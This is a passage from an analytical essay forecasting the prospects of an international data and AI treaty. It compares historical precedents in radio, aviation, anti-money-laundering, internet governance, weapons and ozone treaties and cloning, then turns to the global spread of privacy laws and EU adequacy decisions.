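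The treaty took effect in July 1908 without the US. American delegates had fought hardest for it, but the Senate shelved it. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, blames the radio companies for this. The president of Marconi's American company, a former US attorney general, told senators that the treaty would take the company's property and that radio was too new to regulate.

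Late in 1911 the treaty's members withdrew their invitation to the United States to attend their next conference, in London. The navy had lobbied for the treaty for several years without success, but the prospect of exclusion persuaded the Senate to act. A Senate committee took the treaty up again in February 1912, and the full Senate approved it early in April.

When the Titanic sank on 15 April, killing more than 1,500 people, the Senate had already approved the treaty and the American licensing law had left committee. Howeth therefore rejects the disaster as the main cause of that law, though he thinks it ensured that the law passed. Many other accounts credit the disaster with bringing radio under control. A ship less than 20 miles away missed the distress call because its only radio operator had gone off duty, which a rule on compatible equipment would not have prevented.

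The Titanic disaster had a clearer effect on the London conference, which opened seven weeks later. Delegates required some ships to keep a constant radio watch and others to listen at set times, and they made emergency power compulsory. Britain, Italy and Japan also stopped resisting the exchange of messages between ships, according to Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy*, a report from London that June. The disaster probably hastened that concession, but the rule was already six years old. A serious accident with data or AI would probably matter most if negotiators already had a text to work from.

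### Aviation, where sovereignty came first

Before states could agree on much else about aviation, they had to settle whether the air above a country belonged to that country or was open to everyone, like the high seas. In 1908, at least ten German balloons reportedly landed in France, carrying more than 26 aviators, most of them officers. *The Paris Convention of 1910*, a history by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), explains that France then called a conference to avoid a confrontation.

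Nineteen European states met in Paris in 1910 and drafted 55 articles on matters such as registration, airworthiness and air traffic. No state ratified the draft. ICAO attributes the failure to politics, particularly a dispute over whether states had to treat foreign aircraft like their own. Lyall, a scholar of air law, emphasises Britain's reluctance to let foreigners fly over its territory. The explanations are compatible, since a state that fears foreign aircraft will not want to treat them like its own. In 1911 the British Parliament gave the government power to close the country's airspace.

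The First World War settled the question by showing what aircraft could do to an enemy. Article 1 of the 1919 Paris Convention recognised that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over its airspace. Much of the remaining text closely followed the failed draft of 1910, according to ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention*. Twenty-seven states signed in October 1919, and the convention entered into force in July 1922 with 14 ratifications. Seven of these came from Britain, its dominions and India, which raises the same counting problem as the EU's ratifications do today.

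A ruling in favour of states' sovereignty over their airspace made international rules easier to accept, because a government that could turn away any aircraft gave up little by agreeing on the form of a pilot's licence.

Governments have reached no similar settlement on data. They still disagree about whether a record falls under the authority of the country where it is stored, the country of the person it describes or the home country of the company that holds it. If aviation is a guide, a global data treaty would most likely recognise each state's right to refuse a transfer and set common procedures for the transfers that states allow.

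The US stayed out of the 1919 system, partly because the system was formally linked to the League of Nations, according to ICAO's *ICAN's Global prospects reduced to regionalism*. A treaty with worldwide reach came only during the Second World War. In 1944 the US invited 55 states to Chicago, and 52 signed the convention that created ICAO. The convention entered into force in April 1947 and now has about 190 parties, according to LegaCarta's *Convention on International Civil Aviation*. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970.

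At Chicago, states adopted common technical rules but left the right to fly particular commercial routes mainly to bilateral agreements, a system that Flying (2024) describes as still in place. A data treaty could be limited in the same way, with common forms for everyone and separate agreements on market access.

The end of the war also helped. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a set of case studies the company commissioned on models for AI governance, argues that binding treaties were more likely to succeed in 1944 than they are now, when formal and informal organisations share the work of governance. Microsoft sells AI and has a stake in how governments regulate it, but the next two cases support this argument.

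### Finance without a treaty

Governments fight money laundering largely through rules that have no legal force. Banks began sending payment instructions over SWIFT, their shared messaging network, in 1977, and faster payments helped criminals as well as everyone else. Money laundering was more of a restraint problem than a coordination problem, because a country that asked few questions about deposits could attract money from stricter countries.

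In 1989 the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) with 16 members. In 1990 it issued 40 recommendations for governments, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, either as members or through regional bodies.

The FATF checks compliance by peer review. Officials from other governments study a country's laws, visit it and interview regulators, police and banks. They grade the laws against each recommendation and separately grade how well the system works in practice. The members discuss the draft report, and the FATF publishes the result.

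A country with poor grades gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an agreed plan of reforms. The FATF also keeps a "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea, and calls on governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to the countries on it.

Foreign banks impose most of the penalty for being on the grey list, which carries no fine. They may examine customers from a listed country more closely or stop serving them, because a bank that handles dirty money risks punishment at home. Pakistan went on the list in 2018, changed many of its laws and came off in 2022, which is good evidence that listing can lead a country to change its laws. It is much harder to tell whether listing reduces laundering, because nobody can reliably measure the total amount laundered.

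The pressure also depends on how much a country relies on foreign banks. In 2016 reviewers gave the US the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the US never appeared on the list. A similar system for data might work well on small and middle-sized states but poorly on the US and China.

The US, China and the European Commission all belong to the FATF. A data body on this model would reach only level 2 because its principles would not be binding. Its reviewers would still do some of the work level 5 requires, so a forecaster who looks only for treaties could miss the most effective system available.

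### The internet

The internet is the closest precedent, because it carries most of the data that governments now want to regulate. The US Defense Department started a small network of computers in 1969, and the World Wide Web brought in the general public during the 1990s. Engineers wrote the protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, and a new network could join by adopting them without any government having to sign an agreement.

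Internet names need a central authority. When someone types an address ending in .com or .cn, a computer may have to consult a master list, called the root zone, to find out who keeps the records for that ending. If there were two conflicting lists, the same address could lead to different places.

In 1998 the US government handed coordination of internet names and addresses to a new non-profit corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). But the US Department of Commerce kept a contract with ICANN and the power to approve changes to the root zone. Other governments objected that one country could, in principle, remove another's addresses.

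The dispute peaked at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. ITU records participants from 175 countries. China, Brazil and Iran were among those that wanted governments to have collective control. Shortly before Tunis the EU moved partly towards their position, but the US refused. The compromise left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, which holds discussions but makes no rules.

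In March 2014, less than a year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the US announced that it would give up its role, and it let the contract expire on 1 October 2016. Oversight passed to companies, engineers, users and governments working within ICANN. The transfer was completed eleven years after the Tunis summit and required no treaty.

Some governments did try to use one. In December 2012 ITU members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the revised treaty, 89 did so at the conference and 55 did not. Accounts of the conference often wrongly describe this as a vote. Delegations did vote on a line about states' right of access to telecommunications services, which passed by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions.

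China, Russia and most African and Arab states signed. The US, Japan, India and the EU's members were among those that did not. They objected mainly to provisions on spam and network security, and to an attached resolution on the internet, which they feared would give governments an excuse to control content. The new rules took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted them, and the others stayed under the old ones.

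Data kept moving between the two groups, which suggests that the internet depended very little on the treaty. A data treaty with the same supporters could reach level 3 comfortably and still miss level 4.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists ICANN among the more successful examples of governance through informal norms and notes a proposal to use it as a model for AI. The comparison has limits because ICANN's central task is to maintain a list of top-level internet domains, which everyone wants to be the same worldwide. China uses that list but still blocks many of the sites it leads to, which shows that states can share a network for decades without agreeing on what people may send over it.

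### How a standard enforces itself

In the telegraph, radio and internet cases, a station or network that ignored the common standard lost contact with the others. Nobody had to investigate violations, because the messages failed to arrive. The loss also grew as more states joined. A telegraph office that used its own code would lose contact with two foreign countries in a union of three, but with 19 in a union of 20.

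Members can add to this pressure by treating outsiders worse. The radio treaty of 1906 allowed coastal stations to refuse to pass messages to ships from countries that had not joined. Howeth relates that by 1911 an American naval officer, David Todd, was complaining that foreign stations accepted messages from American ships "through courtesy only".

The incentive to adopt common standards is weakest for the owner of the largest network, who has the least to gain from connecting with smaller ones. Marconi refused to connect with rivals for this reason. A country whose companies dominate cloud storage could likewise oppose rules that make it easier for customers to move their data elsewhere.

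Some parts of data governance are self-enforcing in this way. File formats are the clearest case, since a hospital gains nothing by exporting records in a format nobody else can read. Standard contracts and transfer certificates are similar. The retailer with customers in three markets will use whichever form the regulators accept, because otherwise it cannot lawfully send the records, and the form becomes more useful as more countries recognise it.

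However, a certificate also carries a promise about how the records will be used after the transfer. If the company that receives them secretly uses them to train an AI model, the connection does not fail, and the sender may never find out. The requirement to hold a certificate is self-enforcing, but checking whether companies keep the promise takes audits, or perhaps peer review of the kind the FATF uses.

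Surveillance almost entirely lacks this feature. An intelligence agency that secretly reads foreigners' records gains information while the data keeps flowing. The Schrems rulings were a penalty of sorts for American surveillance, but the first came in 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks, and might not have come without them.

Security restrictions are harder still, because a state that wants less contact with a rival will not fear losing the connection. CERRE's *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems* (2022), a study by a Brussels think tank with support from Huawei, Meta, Qualcomm and Vodafone, distinguishes "divergence", the gradual build-up of different national rules, from "decoupling", the deliberate restriction of technology between countries. Common standards can reduce divergence, at least where countries differ by accident and not over values such as privacy and free speech.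 They do little to prevent decoupling, which CERRE finds mainly between the US and China.

The earlier regimes mostly avoided these subjects. In the 1850s France, Belgium and Prussia promised to keep telegrams secret, but they allowed only governments to write in cipher and let each state block messages it considered a threat to public security. A draft in the *Minutes of the Preliminary Conference on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903) exempted radio stations that served only warships. The treaty of 1906 required naval and military stations only to answer distress calls and limit interference, and the aviation treaty of 1919 had separate rules for military aircraft. The Council of Europe's AI treaty also has an exemption for national security.

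These precedents make a treaty on formats, contracts and certificates fairly plausible by 2046, if it leaves security out. Such a treaty could satisfy level 3, and even level 4 if the US, China and the EU all wanted their companies' paperwork to match. A state that broke a treaty limiting spying or the military use of data would not automatically lose its connection to other states, so the control of nuclear and chemical weapons is a closer comparison for that kind of treaty.

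## Precedents where states had to hold back: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, ozone and cloning

Governments have brought into force treaties that restrict nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer. They have also failed several times, and the first failure was the most ambitious plan.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In November 1945, three months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US, Britain and Canada agreed to seek international control of atomic energy. Consultants to the US State Department, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as their expert, proposed an international authority with a world monopoly on the dangerous parts of the industry. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, this authority would have relied less on inspecting plants than on owning them. A plant that enriches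 uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector may not be able to tell what it is for. But if only the authority may run such plants, finding one run by a state proves a violation.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a veteran adviser to presidents, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. He wanted punishment to be "immediate and certain", with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. Five days after his speech of 14 June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that states would first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to check on one another.

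Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. The Baruch Plan would have let the US keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union gave up its chance to build one. Gromyko's plan would have required the US to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune, in a report excerpted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called the result "a historic agreement". But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it had failed by early 1947.

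Soviet archives suggest better drafting would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but only within the Security Council system, where he kept his veto. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. They point to mutual mistrust, conflicting interests around the world and an American administration that had lost hope by mid-1946.

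They also take encouragement from a short period when influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered handing it to an international body. Few people would have predicted this in 1940. Forecasters should allow for such moments, though a single case cannot show how often they occur or lead to a treaty.

### Atoms for Peace and the inspection bargain

President Eisenhower changed the offer in his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN, proposing an agency that would help states use nuclear technology and try to keep that help from serving military ends. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957, once 26 states had ratified its statute, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear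 energy respectable, turn public attention away from weapons and shape the new world order.

At first the agency could inspect only what governments chose to show it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and in force from March 1970, required most of its parties to accept inspection. It recognises the US, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection of its nuclear material. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

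IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should then hold 110 kg. If the inspectors find only 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

Nuclear inspections required governments to let foreigners into sensitive sites. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Inspections were easier to accept because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

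The audit had a serious gap because it covered only the material a state declared. Iraq, a party to the NPT, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected plants until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. States responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, but each state decides whether to accept it. This history fits Röhrlich's general point that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

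In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, 191 states have joined the treaty, more than have joined any other arms limitation treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since American alliances and pressure also persuaded several governments to stop pursuing them.

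In May 2026 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a final document at their periodic review conference. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the US insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear sites. The IAEA's board had earlier found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The treaty remains in force, but other governments may now doubt whether accepting inspectors protects them from attack.

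### Two weapons treaties, one with inspectors

The US renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, partly because it thought them unreliable and already had nuclear ones. Since the largest Western power had so little to lose, agreement came quickly. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A member country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country or its ally may hold a veto.

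The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would add declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. By July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had spoken in favour of using the chairman's draft as the basis for a decision. On 25 July the US rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect but would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk (International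 Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives*, 2001). Later that year the US asked to abolish the negotiating group, and the Arms Control Association notes that no other country supported this. Some specialists think the talks would have failed anyway, because several other governments wanted to weaken the convention and were holding up the text until they got their way.

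The ban on chemical weapons took longer to negotiate than the ban on biological weapons, but it has worked better. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those talks took another twenty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Parties declare their stocks and the factories that handle dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from a new organisation in The Hague watch the stocks being destroyed and visit commercial plants. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, although governments have avoided using this power. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

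Chemical inspection has limits too. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The punishment was mild, but it followed from a finding of fact, which no body under the Biological Weapons Convention has the power to make.

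Part of the difference is physical. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which requires a large plant and a supply of particular ingredients. A biological weapon can start from a vial, the equipment that grows it also makes vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence before a visit. Mahley's claim that visits would reveal little was therefore reasonable.

Industry's attitude also mattered. Chemical companies helped design the inspections, took part in trials and won the right to protect trade secrets during visits. American drug companies distrusted the biological protocol because a stray sample or a glimpse of a process could reveal the secrets of a product worth billions. The chemical treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and American producers did not want to lose that trade. As with the radio treaty in 1912, the threat of exclusion moved a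 Senate that had been in no hurry, and it approved the chemical treaty five days before the treaty took effect.

Finally, the timing of the Cold War's end helped the chemical weapons treaty. The US and the Soviet Union, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them, before the treaty text was finished. There was no similar understanding on biological inspections in 2001.

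### Ozone: trade penalties, substitutes and science

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989 and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs.

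Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol while researchers were still establishing what caused the Antarctic ozone loss, though most accepted the basic chemistry. To allow for better evidence, the protocol requires regular scientific reviews and lets the parties tighten limits on listed gases without a new round of ratifications. By 1992, the parties had replaced the original 50% cut with an almost complete phase-out in industrial countries, due by 1996.

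Substitutes changed the industry's position on CFCs. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and had long resisted controls. By 1986 it accepted the case for international limits, which would also create a market for the replacements it was developing. US government analysts estimated that the country would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, mainly through fewer skin cancers. That made restraint much easier to achieve than in an arms race.

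Some countries could still have profited by staying out and making CFCs for everyone else. The protocol therefore banned trade in CFCs with non-members, and later trade in products that contained them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country gains 1 point by staying out but loses 2 points multiplied by the members' share of the world market. If members have 30% of the market, the loss is 0.6 and the country does better by staying out, but if they have two-thirds, the loss is 1.33 and it does better by joining. The protocol itself could not take effect until states with about two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. China joined in 1991, and today every member of the UN belongs.

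A data treaty could copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by restricting transfers of personal data to countries that haven't joined. Substitutes would be harder to find for advanced AI. A refrigerator maker could switch to another gas, but a government that gives up a military AI system may find nothing else that does the same job.

### The cloning treaty that never arrived

After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, almost every government agreed that nobody should clone a human being. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to negotiate a treaty to ban it. A forecaster would have had good reason to be optimistic, because no army wanted to clone people and no large industry depended on it.

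The talks failed because states disagreed about whether the treaty should also ban cloning embryos for medical research. The US, Costa Rica and others wanted it to, while Britain, China, Belgium and others wanted to keep that research legal. They couldn't agree to ban reproductive cloning alone, because supporters of the wider ban feared that a narrower treaty would seem to approve the research. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter.

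In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", a phrase each camp could interpret in its own way. The US voted in favour, China voted against and the EU's members split, so the declaration would not have reached even level 2. A separate Council of Europe treaty bans human cloning, but the roughly two dozen European states that have ratified it all belong to one regional organisation. Most other countries that wanted a ban passed their own laws.

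Negotiators on data and AI could easily repeat this failure. Most governments might agree, for example, that companies should protect hospital records, but still fail to conclude a treaty because some insist on adding rules about police access or political speech.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Nuclear weapons have influenced the debate about AI more than any of the other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a systematic review by a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found 43 English-language works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on a nuclear case or theory. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then screened titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up reference lists.

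The uses of nuclear history in thinking about AI fall into four groups: the early years of a powerful technology, security strategy, international institutions, and safety regulation within one country. Hatz's main finding is that most of these uses do not require AI to closely resemble the bomb. Nuclear history offers terms for describing rivalry between states, warnings about what fails, and evidence that governments have seriously discussed radical ideas.

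Hatz reports a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues that bears directly on level 4. They contrast the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance, with the NPT, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability and mutual restraint would mean.

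Hatz also finds that the proposal for an "IAEA for AI" is popular, but that most works discussing it stress its limits. Many favor combining features of several bodies, including ICAO, the aviation agency. The review cannot settle whether the comparison is sound, because it excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case, and some of the sharpest criticism has appeared in magazines and newspapers. It is better evidence of how researchers use nuclear history than of that history's predictive value.

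### Objections to the comparison, and the case for chips

Critics' first objection is that governments owned nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and, as Zaidi and Dafoe observe, are likely to continue whatever governments do. Existing inspections of private industry weaken this objection. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private factories every year, and Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, note that the IAEA audits private installations as well as public ones. Few companies develop the most advanced AI, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that regulators could concentrate on five to ten.

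The ease of copying software is a more serious problem. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while weaponised AI is likely to be neither. Copying also defeats the IAEA's method of accounting, which would show a plant 8 kg short if someone stole 8 kg of plutonium. Copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances.

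Supporters of the comparison answer that advanced chips are to AI what uranium is to nuclear weapons. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of these chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Very few firms can make the chips or the machines that produce them. According to Belfield, each type of nuclear equipment that exporting states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Backovsky and Bryson add that American export controls on chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment.

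Belfield derives from this a bargain modelled on the NPT. An international AI agency would check whether each state regulates its most advanced developers properly, and only states that passed could import the best chips. Like the nuclear bargain, it rewards countries for accepting inspection. Belfield expects it to take years or decades.

The reply has limits that its supporters mostly admit. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre would be harder for inspectors to detect than a hidden store of plutonium. Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing ever more computing power, and he accepts that his case would weaken if better methods let developers use less or spread the work over many sites. Controlling chips also does little about a released model, because people can copy it indefinitely and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. At best, the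 need for chips makes training new frontier models resemble enriching uranium, while the spread of finished models looks more like the case of biological weapons.

These precedents fit data even less well. A file with millions of customer records can be stored on a device the size of a thumbnail, and copying it requires no scarce material. A treaty against the misuse of personal data would have to rely on audits, whistle-blowers and the threat of losing access to other countries' data.

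Some critics argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military uses and that AI does not. Röhrlich replies that governments drew that line through long negotiation, and that most nuclear crises were disputes over where it lay. That is a good answer for a technology that inspectors can examine closely, but satellites are a less encouraging precedent. In the 1970s the US and the Soviet Union could limit long-range missiles without inspectors on the ground, because missile silos no longer looked like launch pads for space rockets. Their talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, partly because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans refused. Inspecting such spacecraft could have exposed secrets unrelated to the treaty. AI seems more like these spacecraft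 than like missile silos, since much the same model can write business software or plan a cyberattack.

Another objection is that states have less motive to restrain AI, because Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon does and AI has produced no comparable event. Röhrlich thinks this story is too simple, because several people who built the nuclear order believed that nobody could stop the bomb from spreading, and the first agency still took more than a decade to set up. Zaidi and Dafoe raise another difference, and I find no good reply to it in nuclear history. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little and it can stop building them, but nobody has identified a point at which better AI stops being useful, so a superpower may never feel that it has enough.

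### How long the treaties took, and what they had in common

| Treaty | Opened | In force | US joined | China joined | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (NPT) | 1968 | 1970 | 1970 | 1992 | Yes, mainly of states without nuclear weapons |
| Biological | 1972 | 1975 | 1975 | 1984 | No |
| Ozone | 1987 | 1989 | 1988 | 1991 | No, but the parties review reported figures and can suspend benefits |
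| Chemical | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 | Yes, of all parties |

All four treaties eventually included both the US and China, so treaties of restraint can reach the equivalent of level 4. But China took so long to join the NPT that a forecast of reaching that level within twenty years would have been wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest equivalent of level 5, because its inspectors have the same legal rights in American and Chinese plants as in those of small states. These dates also leave out the years before a text existed. The NPT, for example, took effect 24 years after the Baruch Plan.

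In each of the four cases, the strongest states had decided they could accept the limit before asking others to. The US had renounced biological weapons, both superpowers had agreed to destroy most of their chemical stocks, and both wanted fewer nuclear rivals. The strongest states were not all willing to accept limits in 1946, when Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, or in 2001, when the US saw no benefit in biological inspections. On cloning, the large states wanted different treaties.

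The nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties also gave hesitant countries a reason to join by offering access to technology, trade or money. Countries that stayed out of the cloning treaty gave up no such benefits. Companies that could have blocked the chemical and ozone agreements came to support them because they had helped write the rules or had a substitute to sell.

Successful verification depended on having something to count, such as kilograms of plutonium, tonnes of nerve agent or the output of a few CFC factories. States can bring a treaty into force without this, and even attract all the major powers, if they are willing to take one another's word, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined that convention and violated it by running a secret biological weapons programme.

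## How rules for data have spread since 1980

Governments have been passing laws on personal data for more than fifty years, and the number of countries with such a law has grown in every decade. If the trend continues, nearly every country will have one by 2046. It is much less certain that these countries will also accept binding international rules on data. Most have so far chosen not to, and states have never limited one another's use of data in the way they limited chemical weapons or CFCs.

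### From guidelines to the GDPR

The German state of Hesse passed the first data privacy law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Several early European laws restricted the export of personal data, and some Americans suspected that the real purpose was to protect European computer companies. In September 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted non-binding privacy guidelines that both sides could accept. One of the eight principles is that an organisation should state why it is collecting data and use it only for that purpose. Members also agreed not to restrict data exports more than privacy requires.

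Four months later the Council of Europe opened Convention 108, which turned similar principles into binding law. It took effect in October 1985, after five countries ratified it. A country must write the principles into its own law before it joins. Once it joins, the other parties may not block data transfers to it on privacy grounds alone, with some exceptions. In 2013, Uruguay became the first country outside Europe to join. Neither the US, which accepted the guidelines, nor China has joined the convention.

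The EU's 1995 directive on data protection gave other countries a stronger reason to protect personal data. It barred companies from sending such data to countries without "adequate" protection, so a country with weak privacy law could lose European business. Each member state wrote the directive into its own law, with differing results. The GDPR, which replaced it in 2018, applies directly in every member state and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. EU countries therefore share a single text and a court to interpret it, but they had already given the EU the power to legislate for them, and no institution has that power over the other 166 UN members.

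### What the count of privacy laws can predict

Graham Greenleaf, a law professor at Macquarie University in Australia, has kept the best-known count of countries with data privacy laws. Ten countries passed their first such law in the 1970s, ten in the 1980s, 20 in the 1990s, 40 in the 2000s and 62 in the 2010s, for a total of 142, according to Greenleaf and Cottier's *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*. By March 2025 the total was 172, as Greenleaf (2025) reports in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*. The pace increased each decade from the 1990s to the 2010s, when an average of 6.2 countries a year passed their first law. Since 2020 the average has been 5.4.

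The number of countries with data privacy laws has to level off soon because few countries are left without one. In 2023 only 18% of UN members had neither a privacy law nor a bill in progress, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (2023). Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* (2025) was the first of nine surveys to conclude that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. In 2020 Greenleaf and Cottier projected that more than 200 countries and self-governing territories would have laws by the end of the decade. Reaching that figure from 172 would take about six new laws a year, so the projection may be only slightly too high.

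Other counts use other definitions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 144 countries with laws in an update covering the end of 2024 (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). A later edition counted 179 out of 240 jurisdictions, covering about 80% of the world's population (Simpson, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*). The later total includes territories as well as states, which probably explains much of the apparent jump from 144 to 179. A trend built from counts with different definitions is therefore unreliable for forecasting.

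The trend supports a confident forecast that nearly every country will have a privacy law by 2046. It gives much less reason to raise the estimate for levels 3 to 5, because a country can pass a privacy law without making any commitment to other countries. Convention 108 is a fair test of whether such commitments follow. Joining should be easy for a country that already has a privacy law, yet just under a third of Greenleaf's 172 countries have joined, and only a fifth have ratified the updated version.

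The count also leaves out the US, which has separate laws for sectors such as health, finance and children's websites but no general one. And it counts very different laws equally. Privacy Laws & Business' *162 national data privacy laws and 20 Bills* finds broadly similar aims but wide differences in scope, rights and duties. China's law is formally modelled on the GDPR, but the Chinese government can obtain almost any data on national security grounds, as CSIS's *Advancing Data Governance in the G7* (2021) points out.

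Passing a privacy law also doesn't necessarily protect people. Researchers at Dakota State University studied 35 years of privacy law and found that rights had grown stronger, but enforcement was uneven and harms such as data breaches had not consistently fallen, according to Help Net Security's *What 35 years of privacy law say*. Greenleaf has become less optimistic. *The global trajectory of 50 years of data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2026) describes an impasse between these laws and companies that make their money from personal data. The European model is changing too, since the European Commission, the EU's executive, has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR.

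### How EU approval works

The retailer with customers in three markets could most easily send its European records to a country with an adequacy decision. This is a formal finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Data can then move there as it does between EU countries, without a special contract or a regulator's permission.

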